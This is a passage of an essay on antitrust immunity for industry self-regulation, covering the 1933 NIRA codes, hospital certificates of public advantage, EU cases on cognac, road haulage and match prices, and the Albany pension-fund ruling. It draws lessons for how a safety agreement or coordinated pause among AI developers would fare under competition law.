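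Under the Act, a trade association drafted a "code of fair competition" for its industry and sent it to the President. He could approve the code only if he found that the association admitted members on fair terms and truly represented the industry, and that the code was not designed to promote monopoly or oppress small businesses. He could attach conditions or make exceptions.

Once the President signed a code, it bound every firm in the industry, including those that had never joined the association. A firm could be fined up to $500 for each day it violated the code. Section 5 of the Act also exempted signed codes, and anything firms did to comply with them, from the antitrust laws.

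According to Cole and Ohanian, Roosevelt approved a code only if the industry raised wages and agreed to bargain with independent unions. By 1934 codes covered more than 500 industries, which accounted for nearly 80% of private employment outside farming. The government had approved roughly one code every working day, which left little time to study any of them.

Most codes restricted competition, most commonly through minimum prices. Some let the code authority, the body that ran the code, set a minimum based on what it considered a fair price or the lowest cost of production. The calculation could include rent, directors' fees, bad debts and a profit margin. In steel and paper, the authority could instead reject any price low enough to "promote unfair competition". Other codes limited production, working hours or investment in new plant.

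Many codes also had an "open-price" system. A firm that planned to cut its price had to tell the code authority, which told the firm's rivals. The firm then had to wait for a set period, while its rivals could try to talk it out of the cut. AI developers would need to avoid a similar effect. A safety agreement might reasonably require a developer to notify an auditor before releasing a model, but if the auditor passed the release date and price on to rivals, they could use the notice to discourage competition.

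The Act's condition against monopoly did little to prevent this. After consumers, businesses and government purchasers complained, the government set up a National Recovery Review Board to investigate. Cole and Ohanian compared its reports with their own list of industries in which the codes had created cartels. The board had studied 16 of those industries and found significant monopoly in all of them.

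### The end of the codes

The codes were hard to enforce. The government relied at first on public pressure. It gave cooperating firms a blue eagle emblem and asked consumers to shop with them. By 1934 many firms were ignoring their codes. In *Failed Cooperation in Heterogeneous Industries under the National Recovery Administration* (1997), the economist Barbara Alexander attributes many of the codes' failures to differences in costs between firms in the same industry. A firm with low costs gains more from undercutting a minimum price than a firm that can barely make a profit at that price.

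The Supreme Court ended the system in *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935). The government had prosecuted the Schechter brothers, who ran kosher poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, under the live poultry code for New York. The code set wages and hours and stopped retailers from choosing individual birds. One charge was that the brothers had sold an unfit chicken.

The Court unanimously overturned the convictions for two reasons. Congress had let the President turn almost any industry proposal into law without giving him adequate standards to apply, and the Schechters' local sales were beyond Congress's power over interstate commerce. Later decisions have greatly expanded the commerce power, but a modern statute that let AI developers write binding rules would still face the first objection. Cole and Ohanian say the Court acted mainly because the Act suspended antitrust law. This seems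 wrong, because Congress can make exceptions to its own antitrust statutes, and the Court did not hold otherwise.

Some industries went on colluding after they lost their exemption. The Interior Department received identical bids from steel companies on 257 occasions between June 1935 and May 1936. The bids were 50% higher than foreign prices, so the department ordered steel from Germany. Roosevelt cancelled the contract under pressure from the steel companies and their workers' union, and the attorney general announced that he would not prosecute the companies. The Department of Justice brought an average of 6.5 new antitrust cases a year from 1935 to 1938, about half as many as in the 1920s.

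Roosevelt eventually changed his mind. By the late 1930s he was complaining of "a concealed cartel system", and he appointed Thurman Arnold, a vigorous enforcer, to run the Antitrust Division.

### Prices under the codes

Cole and Ohanian collected wholesale prices for 19 categories of goods, nearly all of them from industries with codes, and compared them with the price of consumer services, which the codes affected less. They left rubber out of their average because its price rose so much more than the others. Between February and December 1933, prices in the other 18 categories rose by an average of 17% relative to services. By May 1935, the month of the Schechter decision, the increase had reached 23%. Increases over the whole period varied widely between industries, with prices rising 45% for petroleum products and only 2% for cars.

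The coal industry provides a more informative comparison. Producers of bituminous (soft) coal agreed on a code, while producers of anthracite (hard coal) tried to negotiate one with their miners and failed:

| Relative price, February 1933 = 100 | April 1933 | December 1933 | May 1935 | June 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bituminous coal (code) | 98.4 | 114.1 | 117.0 | 117.8 |
| Anthracite (no code) | 91.8 | 91.9 | 80.8 | 84.1 |

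From April 1933, just before the Act, to May 1935, the relative price of bituminous coal rose by 19%, while that of anthracite fell by 12%. This is decent evidence that the code raised prices, but part of the gap probably has other causes. Households heated with anthracite and were switching to oil and gas. Bituminous coal went largely to factories and railways, which needed more of it as the economy recovered. The code also raised miners' wages, so some of the price increase covered higher costs. More broadly, the dollar weakened after the United States abandoned the gold standard in April 1933, which raised the prices of many traded goods.

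A study of cement plants avoids some of these problems. In *Cementing the Case for Collusion under the National Recovery Administration* (2013), Mark Chicu, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth looked at how each plant's price responded to the costs of its nearest neighbour. Cement is expensive to transport, so nearby plants are close competitors, and a plant can charge more when its neighbour's costs are higher. They found this pattern before the codes, but it disappeared once the codes took effect, which suggests that the plants had stopped competing on price.

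The officials wanted prices to rise, so none of this means that supervision failed. We cannot learn from the codes how well a regulator that wanted low prices would have controlled the same industries. The codes are better evidence of what companies will ask for. When trade associations were allowed to write rules on fair competition, they put minimum prices in many of them, despite a statutory condition against monopoly. This is a good reason for an AI statute to follow California's ride-hailing law and keep prices out of the agreement.

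### The codes and the recovery

Economists also disagree about whether the codes made the Depression last longer. Cole and Ohanian built two versions of a model of the American economy, one with competition everywhere and one in which firms in about a third of the economy could collude after agreeing on wages with their workers. In 1936, output was 3% below trend in the competitive version, 14% below in the partly cartelised version, and about 25% below in the actual economy. They concluded that the policies explain about 60% of the gap between actual and trend output.

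This result covers a longer period and more policies than the Act, though it is often summarised as a verdict on the Act. In the model, collusion and high wages continue until 1939, so the result also reflects the stronger unions that followed a 1935 labour law and the years of weak antitrust enforcement. The economists also chose one of the model's settings so that wages in the cartelised industries would end up 20% above the competitive level, as manufacturing wages did.

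In the model, high wages caused most of the lost output. When a quarter of industries colluded, long-run output was 14% lower than under competition if workers had strong bargaining power, but only 3% lower if they had none. An AI safety agreement would not normally force developers to raise wages, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to its effect on output. Such an agreement could still raise prices and transfer a lot of money from customers to developers while barely changing national output.

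Gauti Eggertsson argues in *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (2012) that the Act helped the recovery. In his model, interest rates are near zero and people put off spending because they expect prices to keep falling. A policy that makes them expect higher prices encourages them to spend now, and under those conditions this can outweigh the usual harm from monopoly. The disagreement matters less for AI than for economic history, because Eggertsson's argument depends on an emergency in which higher prices are useful.

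### Hospital mergers with a state certificate

Under the hospital programmes, by contrast, states approved mergers that would reduce competition and then tried to keep prices down. They approved each merger with a certificate of public advantage, which is meant to shield it from federal antitrust law through state-action immunity. A state health department or attorney general issues the certificate if the merger's benefits seem likely to outweigh the loss of competition, and is then supposed to supervise the hospitals while the certificate is in force.

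Wisconsin passed the first such law in 1991, and ten mergers have gone ahead under certificates, according to Chun, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Substitutes for Federal Antitrust*. Seven of the ten joined the only two general hospitals in their area. Every certificate limited either price increases or profit margins.

A staff review by the FTC (2022) brought together studies of four of these mergers. Christopher Garmon and Kishan Bhatt, who studied all four, compared each one with a weighted mix of other hospital systems, an approach called a synthetic control. The aim is to estimate what the merged hospitals would have charged if they had stayed separate. The table shows price changes for inpatient care relative to comparison hospitals, mostly for patients with private insurance:

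| Hospital system | What the state limited | Prices under the certificate | Prices after it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission, North Carolina (1995–2016) | Margins and costs | Up at least 20% in one study (to 2008), and 25% on average in another (to 2015) | Up another 38% |
| Benefis, Montana (1996–2009) | Revenue | Close to those of hospitals in other two-hospital markets | Up at least 20% |
| Palmetto, South Carolina (from 1997) | Rates and revenue, for the first five years | No larger increase than at comparable hospitals | The certificate did not end |
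| MaineHealth, Maine (2009–2015): Southern Maine Medical Center | Margin | Up 8% to 13%, which could be chance | Up almost 50% |
| MaineHealth, Maine: Maine Medical Center | Nothing | Up 38% | Up 62% |

The last figure is probably measured from before the merger rather than added to the 38%, since the FTC gives an average of 50% for the two periods together.

Garmon and Bhatt (2022), in *Certificates of Public Advantage and Hospital Mergers*, concluded that a properly designed certificate can hold prices down even without competition, but that two of the four they studied were badly designed and let the hospitals evade regulation. The Benefis certificate is the best example of one that worked. Palmetto's prices also stayed in line, but it still had competitors nearby, so state regulation may not have been the reason.

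MaineHealth's case shows how a company can get around a narrow rule. When MaineHealth bought a hospital, the state limited that hospital's profit margin but not the margin of MaineHealth's main hospital, about 20 miles away in Portland, where prices then rose sharply. An insurer that needed both hospitals in its network would have had little choice but to pay the higher prices. An AI developer could do something similar if a regulator capped the price of consumer subscriptions but not what businesses paid for the same model.

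Limiting margins is also a weak way to control prices. If a state lets a hospital keep 5% of its revenue as profit, a hospital that spends $9,500 on a patient can charge $10,000. If it lets its spending rise to $11,400, it can charge $12,000, and its profit rises from $500 to $600. North Carolina capped Mission's costs as well as its margin, but Mission's prices still rose faster than its peers' prices. An economist the state hired in 2011 described how hard it was to write rules that prevented evasion and still worked as the industry changed.

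### The hospitals' defence

Hospitals seeking certificates usually say that a merger will save money, improve care and keep a struggling hospital open. In Asheville, North Carolina, the two hospitals that became Mission emphasised that one of them was financially weak. States with large rural areas have good reason to take the risk of closure seriously, since patients may be better off with high prices than with a long drive to the nearest emergency room.

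The FTC staff reply that a certificate is unnecessary if a hospital would fail without a merger, because the agency would be unlikely to challenge that merger. They add that in the last four certificate mergers the FTC investigated, the hospitals had enough money to stay independent. They also know of no study showing that the promised benefits appeared.

The FTC is not neutral on certificates, because they stop it from blocking mergers and it has campaigned against them for years. Bhatt also presented early results on Palmetto while he was a fellow at the agency. The chief executive of Benefis said he did not observe the price increases the researchers found there. But the research also found that some certificates did control prices, so it does not simply repeat the FTC's position.

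Ballad Health is the largest test of the hospitals' argument. It was formed in 2018, when two rival systems merged with the approval of Tennessee and Virginia, and it is now the only hospital option for most of the 1.1 million people in a 29-county area. KFF Health News reports that Ballad has largely kept its hospitals open, but state documents show that it missed about three-fourths of Tennessee's quality goals over four fiscal years.

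Tennessee then held Ballad to a lower standard and decided to withhold its performance data from the public for two years, as KFF Health News reported in *Ballad Health's Hospital Monopoly Underperformed. Then Tennessee Lowered the Bar*. A state has few good options when a hospital monopoly it approved performs poorly, because it can't easily separate the hospitals again and can't close them.

### Lower prices and more deaths

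The newest study is more favourable to certificates on price, but not on quality. Chun and colleagues followed seven of the ten certificate mergers, covering 39 hospitals, for four years each. They compared these with 44 mergers that had no certificate conditions, giving more weight to those that reduced competition by a similar amount. Their control group was 266 hospitals that did not merge.

Relative to the control group, prices fell by 7.3% after certificate mergers and rose by 6% after ordinary ones. But among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, the share who died within 30 days of being treated for a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia rose by 0.8 percentage points after certificate mergers, from an average of 13.8%. It rose by 0.5 points after ordinary mergers.

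The difference between those two increases could be due to chance. The difference was clearer for heart attacks and heart failure, where the increases were 0.9 and 0.7 points greater under certificates. Among the mergers that reduced competition the most, the difference in overall deaths was also statistically significant, at 0.5 points.

The economists offer a plausible explanation. Suppose a hospital can charge at most P dollars per patient and basic treatment costs C dollars. The hospital also decides how much to spend on quality, which attracts more patients. In their model, the most profitable amount to spend on quality per patient is:

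ε / (1 + ε) × (P − C)

Here ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which the number of patients grows when the hospital raises quality by 1%. In an invented example, the price limit is $12,000, basic treatment costs $8,000 and ε is 1, so the hospital spends $2,000 per patient on quality. A merger leaves patients with fewer alternatives, so they respond less to quality. If ε drops to 0.5, the hospital spends $1,333 per patient on quality. If the state also lowers the price limit to $11,000, that spending drops to $1,000.

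Without a price limit, the merged hospital could charge more, which would make each extra patient more profitable and give it a reason to spend more on quality. A binding limit removes that reason. The data fit this account, since hospitals with lower price growth tended to have larger increases in deaths among certificate mergers, but ordinary mergers showed no such pattern.

Chun and colleagues estimate that certificates reduced spending by $551 million a year, but that the extra deaths represented a loss of $575 million. These figures are too close for the difference to mean much, although the economists valued each life at only $2.5 million, and a higher value would make certificates look worse. The study also leaves out the three earliest mergers, including Mission and Benefis. Mission's largest increases came several years into its certificate, so a four-year study might have missed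 them anyway. Ballad has a large influence on the results because it began with about 19 hospitals.

Similar evidence comes from Albany, Georgia, where a hospital merger survived even though the Supreme Court had refused it immunity in *Phoebe Putney*. Garmon and Kmitch (2018), in *Hospital mergers and antitrust immunity*, found that prices jumped in the first year and then moved back towards those of comparison hospitals, while quality of care got significantly worse on many measures. That merger had no certificate, so a price limit cannot be the only reason quality declines after a merger.

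A supervisor of AI developers who checks only subscription prices could therefore miss much of the harm. Developers protected from competition might keep the price at $20 a month but tighten usage limits, answer more slowly or stop fixing errors. A coordinated pause makes this harder to detect, because the supervisor has approved slower improvement. The supervisor would need to distinguish delays that the safety rule requires from those that only save the developers money.

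### When supervision ends

The largest price increases came after states stopped supervising the hospitals, often because the hospitals had asked them to. Montana ended the Benefis certificate at the hospital's urging, despite its attorney general's objections. North Carolina repealed its law in 2015 after Mission lobbied for the repeal. The for-profit chain HCA bought Mission in 2019, although the state had approved Mission's certificate partly to keep such chains out.

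Supervision can also weaken while a certificate is still in force. Soon after West Virginia approved a hospital merger in Huntington, the legislature removed the board that had approved it, halved the supervising agency's funding and cut many of its staff. A court might well ask whether the agency could still provide active supervision.

In 2020, South Carolina agreed to extend Palmetto's old certificate to hospitals that Palmetto's successor, Prisma Health, wanted to buy from another company. A rival hospital sued, and a state administrative court ruled that the extension went beyond the purposes of the certificate law. Prisma dropped the purchase. An AI statute could likewise let smaller developers and customers sue when an agency expands an approved agreement.

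Tennessee will stop supervising quality and access at Ballad in 2028. According to BillTrack50's summary of the enacted measure, *TN HB2278* (2026), Ballad's certificate expires on 30 June 2028, but the price limits remain for another five years or until a new acute care hospital opens in the area. The attorney general will supervise the limits, and Ballad must pay for that supervision under the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2414* (2026).

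While legislators were considering the bill, three FTC directors warned about this in *Tennessee House Bill 2278/Senate Bill 2414* (2026), a letter to state representative David Hawk. They wrote that a monopoly freed from both antitrust law and state oversight is in many ways "the worst possible outcome for patients". The study of deaths adds to the concern, because the law keeps the limit on prices but drops the supervision of quality.

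Legislators hope that competitors will enter the market. The state House added an amendment to let new acute care hospitals open without a regulator's permission, according to the Manchester Times' *House passes Ballad Health monopoly appeal, heeds some of the FTC’s advice*. But few may open, because acute care is often the least profitable part of a hospital's business.

A safety agreement between AI developers would be easier to end than a hospital merger, because the developers would still be separate companies with their own staff and models. If the government's approval expired, they could go back to competing immediately, and antitrust law would again apply to anything they agreed on afterwards. An expiry date would protect AI customers for this reason, but in Asheville and Great Falls, where the hospitals had already merged, expiry removed the only protection patients had. However,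 the steel companies' identical bids suggest that companies used to cooperating may continue after their exemption ends, unless the government is willing to prosecute them.

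## Cognac prices: why ministerial extension gives no immunity in the European Union

French cognac producers got their government to make their agreed prices binding on the whole trade, but unlike the American industries that wrote codes in 1933, they had no exemption from competition law. In *BNIC v Clair* (1985), the European Court of Justice held that the ban on cartels applied to their agreement even though a minister had extended it.

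### How the cognac trade set its prices

The cognac trade board, the Bureau national interprofessionnel du cognac (BNIC), was partly public and partly private. A ministerial order created it in 1941. The agriculture minister appointed its members, but chose most of them from lists that trade associations drew up. They sat in two "families", one for winegrowers and one for the dealers who bought from them. A government commissioner attended every meeting.

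The families had agreed on prices every year since 1957. By 1977 the board was struggling to enforce them, according to the *Opinion of Advocate General* (1984), Gordon Slynn's advice to the Court of Justice before it ruled. The board therefore asked to use a 1975 law that let ministers extend a trade agreement to everyone in the region. Any sale that broke an extended agreement was void.

On 7 November 1980 the families agreed on minimum prices for wine, young spirit and finished cognac, and a ministerial decree extended them 20 days later. Guy Clair, a dealer, then bought just over 146 hectolitres of spirit below the minimum price. The European Commission estimated that his savings would have let him cut his prices by 27% for cognac in casks and 15% for cognac in bottles.

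The board sued Clair for damages and asked a French court to annul his purchases. He replied that the agreement violated Article 85 of the European treaty (now Article 101), and the French court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

### Why the minister's decree did not help

The board argued that it was a public body and that its agreement was only advice to the minister, who made the real decision. The Court disagreed because two groups of traders had agreed on a price. It made no difference that they had met inside a public body or that a minister later bound everyone else to that price. The request for an extension counted against the traders, because the Court held that an agreement on a minimum price, submitted to the authorities so that it will bind the whole market, is by nature intended to distort competition.

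Slynn reasoned that public policy entered the process only after the families had made a bargain in their own commercial interest. The government had refused to extend the 1982/83 agreement because the prices were too high, and Slynn thought this tended to confirm that the traders had already made a decision of their own. In an American court, the same refusal would be good evidence of active supervision.

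The Commission had used similar reasoning in its *Commission Decision of 15 December 1982* (1982), which fined the board 160,000 ECU (the forerunner of the euro) over its minimum prices for finished cognac. Each year's agreement had bound the board's member associations for at least three weeks before the minister extended it. An extension also presupposes an agreement that already binds its signatories.

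In 1976 the government commissioner had set minimum cognac prices himself, and the Commission accepted that his decision was not a cartel agreement. Article 85 therefore applied to a price floor chosen by the trade but not to a similar one chosen by an official.

The price floor mainly affected cheap brands. In 1979 it was FF 10.74 a bottle, while Hennessy, Martell and other famous houses charged more than FF 20. A German merchant called the floor "acceptable only to firms which have a very large advertising budget". If a firm refused to raise its prices, the board withdrew its sales vouchers and asked the tax office to deny it transport papers, which stopped it from trading in cognac.

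The board said the price floor protected quality. The Commission replied that the rules on distilling and ageing already did so, that the floor did not help detect bad cognac sold at a high price, and that it gave sellers no chance to prove their cheap cognac was good.

In January 1982 the board tried another method, announcing that any sale below a threshold price would trigger quality inspections of both the seller and the buyer. It withdrew the plan only after the Commission intervened. A regulator reviewing an AI safety agreement should watch for similar measures, such as extra audits for developers that cut their prices.

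At the time, companies had to notify the Commission of an agreement to get an exemption from the ban. The board said in 1979 that it would do so, but never did. The Court heard that the government commissioner had told the board not to, because notifying would have meant admitting that Article 85 applied. His advice may not have changed the outcome, since the Commission said it would have refused the exemption anyway.

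### France's own violation

*BNIC v Aubert* (1987) concerned a limit on output. Cognac growers could market 4.5 hectolitres of pure alcohol per hectare without charge, and owed the board FF 300 for every hectolitre above that, up to a ceiling. The board claimed FF 7,916, equivalent to the charge on about 26 excess hectolitres, from Yves Aubert, one of 465 winegrowers who had refused to pay.

The government seemed more involved this time, because its commissioner had signed a decision setting the quotas before the families signed their agreement. In the Court of Justice's *Opinion of Advocate General* (1987), Slynn examined the minutes. The board had drafted the plan, and the commissioner had objected to one figure, a maximum yield of 10 hectolitres per hectare. The members kept the figure and resolved not to sign if he changed anything beyond the wording, and his decision set the maximum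 at 10.

The Court of Justice held in *Judgment of the Court* (1987) that the agreement was illegal because a penalty for producing more makes it harder for a grower to improve his position against his rivals. The board pointed out that 63,000 winegrowers depended on the trade, but the Court said this could matter only in an application for an exemption.

The judges also held that the ministerial order violated the treaty. Member states may not adopt measures that make the competition rules ineffective, and an order that makes a cartel agreement binding on everyone strengthens the cartel. When a state extends such an agreement, the agreement therefore remains illegal and the state also violates the treaty.

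### How much can a government leave to an industry?

Article 101 is addressed to companies, but the Court derives a duty for member states by reading it together with their general duty to cooperate with the Union, now in Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union. *Van Eycke* (1988), a case about Belgian tax relief on savings accounts, set out the standard rule that a state may not require or encourage a cartel or reinforce its effects. A state also may not delegate economic decisions to private companies, because its rules would then be legislation in name only.

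Governments often consult an industry before they regulate its prices, and the Court has had to decide when this becomes delegation:

| Case | Who proposed the price | What the state did | Did the Court accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reiff* (1993), German road haulage | Experts from the trade, who had to consider the public interest | The minister could take part in meetings and set the tariff himself | Yes |
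| *Centro Servizi Spediporto* (1995), Italian road haulage | A committee with a majority of officials, bound by public-interest criteria | Approved the tariff and could set it without a proposal | Yes |
| *Librandi* (1998), Italian road haulage | A similar committee, but officials had lost their majority | The same | Yes, if the state applied the criteria and kept its powers |
| *Arduino* (2002), Italian lawyers' fees | A council made up only of lawyers | The minister could have the draft changed and had to consult two public bodies | Yes |
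| *API* (2014), Italian road haulage | A board on which eight of the ten members represented carriers and their customers | Issued the figures as a decree without reviewing them | No |

The scheme in the Court of Justice's *API (Judgment)* (2014) set minimum prices for road haulage, based on carriers' operating costs. For a small van driving 150 kilometres, the minimum was about €136. A carrier that had charged less had up to a year to demand the difference from its customer.

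The board that set these figures decided by majority vote, and the state's representatives had no veto. The law mentioned road safety but gave the board no precise criteria. According to minutes cited by the Commission, one member had opposed a proposal because of his own association's interests. The Court concluded that the board was an association of companies and that EU law did not allow Italy to make the board's prices compulsory.

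Carriers and customers both sat on the board, just as growers and dealers had negotiated the cognac prices. These cases suggest that the Court won't accept opposing interests as a substitute for a decision by the state, though they are a useful safeguard in bargaining over ride-hailing drivers' pay.

*Arduino* is harder to reconcile with this approach. Lawyers wrote their own fee scale, and the Court of Justice relied largely on the minister's power to have it changed. The US Supreme Court rejected such "mere potential" for supervision in the title insurance case. But in *API* the Court of Justice also looked for actual review. A government that wants an AI safety rule to survive should plan to meet that stricter standard.

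Italy also defended the haulage prices as a safety measure. The Court accepted that road safety can be a legitimate goal, but the law contained no explanation of how minimum prices would make lorries safer. The law also exempted contracts for up to 100 kilometres a day, and it gave carriers that charged less than the minimum no way to prove that they followed the safety rules. Roadworthiness tests and limits on driving hours would protect the public better and restrict competition less.

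The Court left open whether a safety goal could justify a compulsory price agreement. Since *Wouters* (2002), a case about partnerships between lawyers and accountants, it has allowed some restrictions that are necessary for a legitimate aim. In December 2023, in cases about football and skating, it ruled that this approach does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition. A coordinated pause would probably be such an agreement, because it directly limits output.

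The exemption in Article 101(3) may not help a government either, because it appears not to apply to state measures, according to Chilling Competition's *On the application of competition law to state measures* (2014), a commentary on *API*.

Italy had already given the board's task to a department of the transport ministry in September 2012, before the ruling. A government could set an AI safety rule the same way, asking developers for evidence about a dangerous-capability test but having its own officials set the threshold.

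### Companies that obey an illegal law

Companies are not liable under EU competition law for anticompetitive conduct, such as joining a cartel, if national law requires it or leaves them no room to compete. The Court of Justice set out this state compulsion defence in *Ladbroke* (1997). *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi (Competition)* (2003), usually known as the CIF judgment, explains when that protection ends.

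In 1923 Italy gave a consortium of match manufacturers the exclusive right to make and sell matches in the country. The state set the price, and a five-person committee, four of whom represented the manufacturers, divided production among them. A German match company complained that it was having trouble selling in Italy, and in 2000 the Italian competition authority ordered the consortium to stop allocating quotas.

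The consortium argued that the authority had no power to overrule Italian legislation. The Court held that it had a duty to do so. National courts and authorities must ignore any national law that conflicts with EU law, even if the companies were right to think that they had to obey it. What the companies risk depends on what the law required of them:

| What national law did | Conduct before the authority's decision | Conduct after the decision becomes final |
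|---|---|---|
| Required the restriction | No penalties, and a defence against other businesses | Penalties possible |
| Only encouraged it or made it easier | Penalties possible, but the law is a mitigating factor | Penalties possible |

The defence against other businesses is valuable because it should also stop claims for damages. But it covers only what the law required. The match makers said that fixed prices and compulsory quotas had left them nothing to compete over. The Court replied that companies can compete on more than price, and that the law had not said how to divide the quotas. The manufacturers had also traded quotas among themselves and made a supply deal with a large foreign rival, Swedish Match. The Court left it to the Italian judges to decide how much freedom the companies had.

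Suppose a member state required AI developers to join a pause scheme but let them choose its length. The developers would probably escape fines for joining but could be liable for the length they chose. If the statute also fixed the length, they would have a much better defence until an authority or court set the statute aside.

An American state can make a private price agreement lawful, as California did for its raisin growers, but an EU member state cannot authorise an agreement that the treaty forbids. Courts in both systems ask how closely officials reviewed a proposal. In the United States, close review can immunise an agreement between competitors, while in Europe it helps show that the state made the decision itself. Proposing a price jointly is therefore riskier in Europe. American truckers kept their immunity when they proposed joint rates to a state commission, but the cognac families'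 agreement was already illegal when they sent it to the minister.

### The exemption for farmers

The EU's own legislature has more freedom, at least in agriculture. Under the treaty, competition rules apply to farm products only as far as EU legislation provides. The cognac board tried to rely on this too, but the treaty treats spirits as industrial products.

Under Regulation 1308/2013, the main EU law on farm markets, a recognised industry organisation can ask its government to extend some of its rules, making them binding on non-members in the region for a limited time. The organisation must normally account for at least two-thirds of the region's production or trade, or 60% for fruit and vegetable producers. The rules can cover subjects such as market reporting, environmental protection and stricter production standards, but they may not fix prices or quotas, which is what the cognac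 families did.

*Regulation (EU) 2021/2117* added a separate exemption, Article 210a, for sustainability agreements. According to Clark Hill's *French Wine Sustainability Agreement Approved*, an agreement must involve agricultural producers, concern farm products, aim for a higher standard than the law requires, and restrict competition only where indispensable to reaching that standard.

A restriction is indispensable only if the farmers could not have met the standard separately or with a milder restriction. Suppose that growing grapes without certain pesticides costs an extra 20 cents per litre of wine, and buyers will not pay more unless all their suppliers charge more. A common surcharge of 20 cents might pass the test. An agreement on the whole price would be harder to justify, because the farmers could cover the extra cost and still compete on the rest of the price.

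Unlike Article 101(3), Article 210a does not require that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. This would make it a useful model for an AI pause, which would have trouble meeting that requirement. As a safeguard, competition authorities can order changes to an agreement that threatens to eliminate competition.

Farmers can use the exemption without prior approval, but they can also ask the European Commission for an opinion. On 25 March 2025, Pays d'Oc, a wine organisation in southern France, submitted the first request that led to one. It wanted to set indicative prices for bulk wine for two years, according to Vitisphere's *Pays d’Oc to set indicative prices for its organic and HVE-certified wines* (2025). The agreement covered organic wine and wine with a French environmental certificate called Haute Valeur Environnementale (HVE).

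The Commission found the agreement compatible with Article 210a on 15 July 2025 and released the opinion two weeks later, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes its first opinion on the compatibility of a sustainability agreement* (2025). Until then, the reasoning was not public, and Slaughter and May's *EC issues first opinion on the compatibility of a sustainability agreement* noted that the grounds for treating the restrictions as indispensable were still unknown. Jones Day's *EU Commission Approves French Winemakers' Sustainable Cooperation Agreement* reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, hoped the opinion would encourage other producers to apply.

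The Pays d'Oc prices are guidance, and buyers and sellers still negotiate the actual price. A dealer in Clair's position could therefore buy for less without being sued. Even so, a published price can make it easier for producers to raise prices together, so the two-year limit is a sensible precaution.

AI developers could not simply ask for an equivalent of Article 210a, because the treaty has no clause for software like the one for farming. The Commission might instead adopt a block exemption, a regulation that applies Article 101(3) to a whole category of agreements, but those agreements would still have to meet the conditions in Article 101(3). The Court of Justice can also create an exemption without legislation, as it did in Albany, a case about Dutch pension funds.

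## Dutch pension funds: the Albany exemption for collective agreements

A Dutch minister can make every company in an industry join a pension fund set up by its employers' associations and unions. Albany International, a textile company, argued that this amounted to enforcing a cartel. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *Albany International* (1999), ruling that agreements of this kind fall outside the ban on cartels, so a government is free to extend them. The cognac growers had no such exemption, so a minister's decree could not protect their prices from the ban.

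### How a fund becomes compulsory

The Dutch state pays everyone a basic pension tied to the minimum wage. Most employees also get a supplementary pension through work, and anyone can buy more from an insurer. When the case arose, the state and work pensions together were usually meant to provide 70% of final salary after 40 years' work.

Under a 1949 law, employers and unions agreed to set up a pension fund for their industry. They could then ask the minister for social affairs to make participation compulsory, provided he considered their organisations representative enough. He could not do so without a request, and he had to consult the Social and Economic Council and the Insurance Board, a public body that supervised insurers and pension funds. Once he issued the order, employers throughout the industry owed contributions for their workers, and the fund could collect them through the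 courts. The minister could end the obligation later. If the fund changed its rules, he had to end the obligation unless he declared he had no objection to the change.

Employers and unions held equal numbers of seats on each fund's board. The textile fund accepted all workers without a medical examination and charged an average contribution regardless of their age or health.

The Dutch government said in 1949 that it wanted to stop employers from gaining an advantage over others by not offering pensions. Compulsory membership became the norm. Advocate General Francis Jacobs (1999), in *Albany International BV v Stichting Bedrijfspensioenfonds Textielindustrie*, reported that 66 of 81 industry funds were compulsory and that 80% of employees had to belong to one.

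### Why Albany refused to pay

Albany had belonged to the textile fund since 1975. Albany said a worker could expect at most 200 guilders a month (about €90) from the fund after 50 years. In 1981, Albany bought extra cover from an insurance company to bring its workers up to the 70% target. In 1989, the fund raised its pensions to the same level, which made Albany's extra scheme largely redundant, and Albany asked to leave the fund.

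The fund refused to release Albany, which employed 110 of the fund's roughly 8,800 members. The fund had to release a company only if the company had already had an equivalent scheme six months before the industry asked for compulsory membership, and Albany's scheme was too recent. The Insurance Board agreed that the fund had no duty to release Albany, but advised it to do so anyway, or at least give the company a period of notice. The fund ignored this non-binding advice and in 1992 demanded about 36,700 guilders (€16,700) in contributions, interest and costs.

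Albany challenged the demand in a Dutch court, arguing that compulsory membership violated the European treaty. Brentjens, a building materials company, and Drijvende Bokken, which came under the fund for transport and ports, brought similar challenges. The Court of Justice decided all three cases on the same day.

### The Court's reasoning

Albany described the scheme as an agreement between competing employers. It stopped them from buying pensions elsewhere and shut insurers out of a large market. Most other Dutch industries had a similar scheme. Albany argued that the minister had reinforced a cartel by making membership compulsory.

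The CJEU noted that the treaty called for a social policy as well as undistorted competition, and that it required the European Commission to promote collective bargaining between employers and workers. The Court accepted that such bargaining inevitably restricts competition, but reasoned that employers and unions could not pursue the treaty's social aims if the cartel ban applied to their agreements. It concluded that agreements reached in collective bargaining to improve working conditions fall outside Article 101(1) because of their "nature and purpose".

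The pension agreement met the nature requirement because organisations representing employers and workers had negotiated it, and the purpose requirement because a pension is part of a worker's pay.

The Court then considered whether the minister could make the agreement binding on companies that had not signed it. A state may not reinforce the effects of an illegal cartel, but this agreement was not one, so the Netherlands could extend it to those companies.

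The exemption, not the minister's order or review, made the agreement lawful. European AI developers would likewise need an agreement that is lawful in itself before a government could safely extend it.

The exemption is also unusually strong. Under Article 101(3), a court would weigh an agreement's harm to competitors against its benefits, but it does not do this for exempt agreements. Judges therefore have a good reason to keep the exempt category small.

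### The fund's monopoly

The treaty also restricts monopolies, so the Court had more to decide after exempting the agreement from the cartel ban. It held that the textile fund was a business, even though the fund made no profit. The fund set its own contributions and benefits, and pensions depended on how well it invested, so it competed with insurance companies. The minister's order gave it the exclusive right to manage the industry's supplementary pensions, which put it in a dominant position.

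A state may give a company a monopoly as long as this does not lead the company to abuse its position. Under what is now Article 106(2), the state may also restrict competition where a service of general interest would otherwise be unworkable. The Court accepted this defence because the fund could collapse if membership were voluntary.

Suppose an industry has three equal groups of workers, whose pensions cost €1,000, €2,000 and €3,000 a year. The fund charges the average, €2,000, for each worker. If employers may leave, those whose workers have the cheapest pensions go to a private insurer, and the average cost for the remaining workers rises to €2,500. Employers of the middle group now pay more than their workers' pensions cost, so they leave too. The fund then has to charge €3,000 for the workers who most need it.

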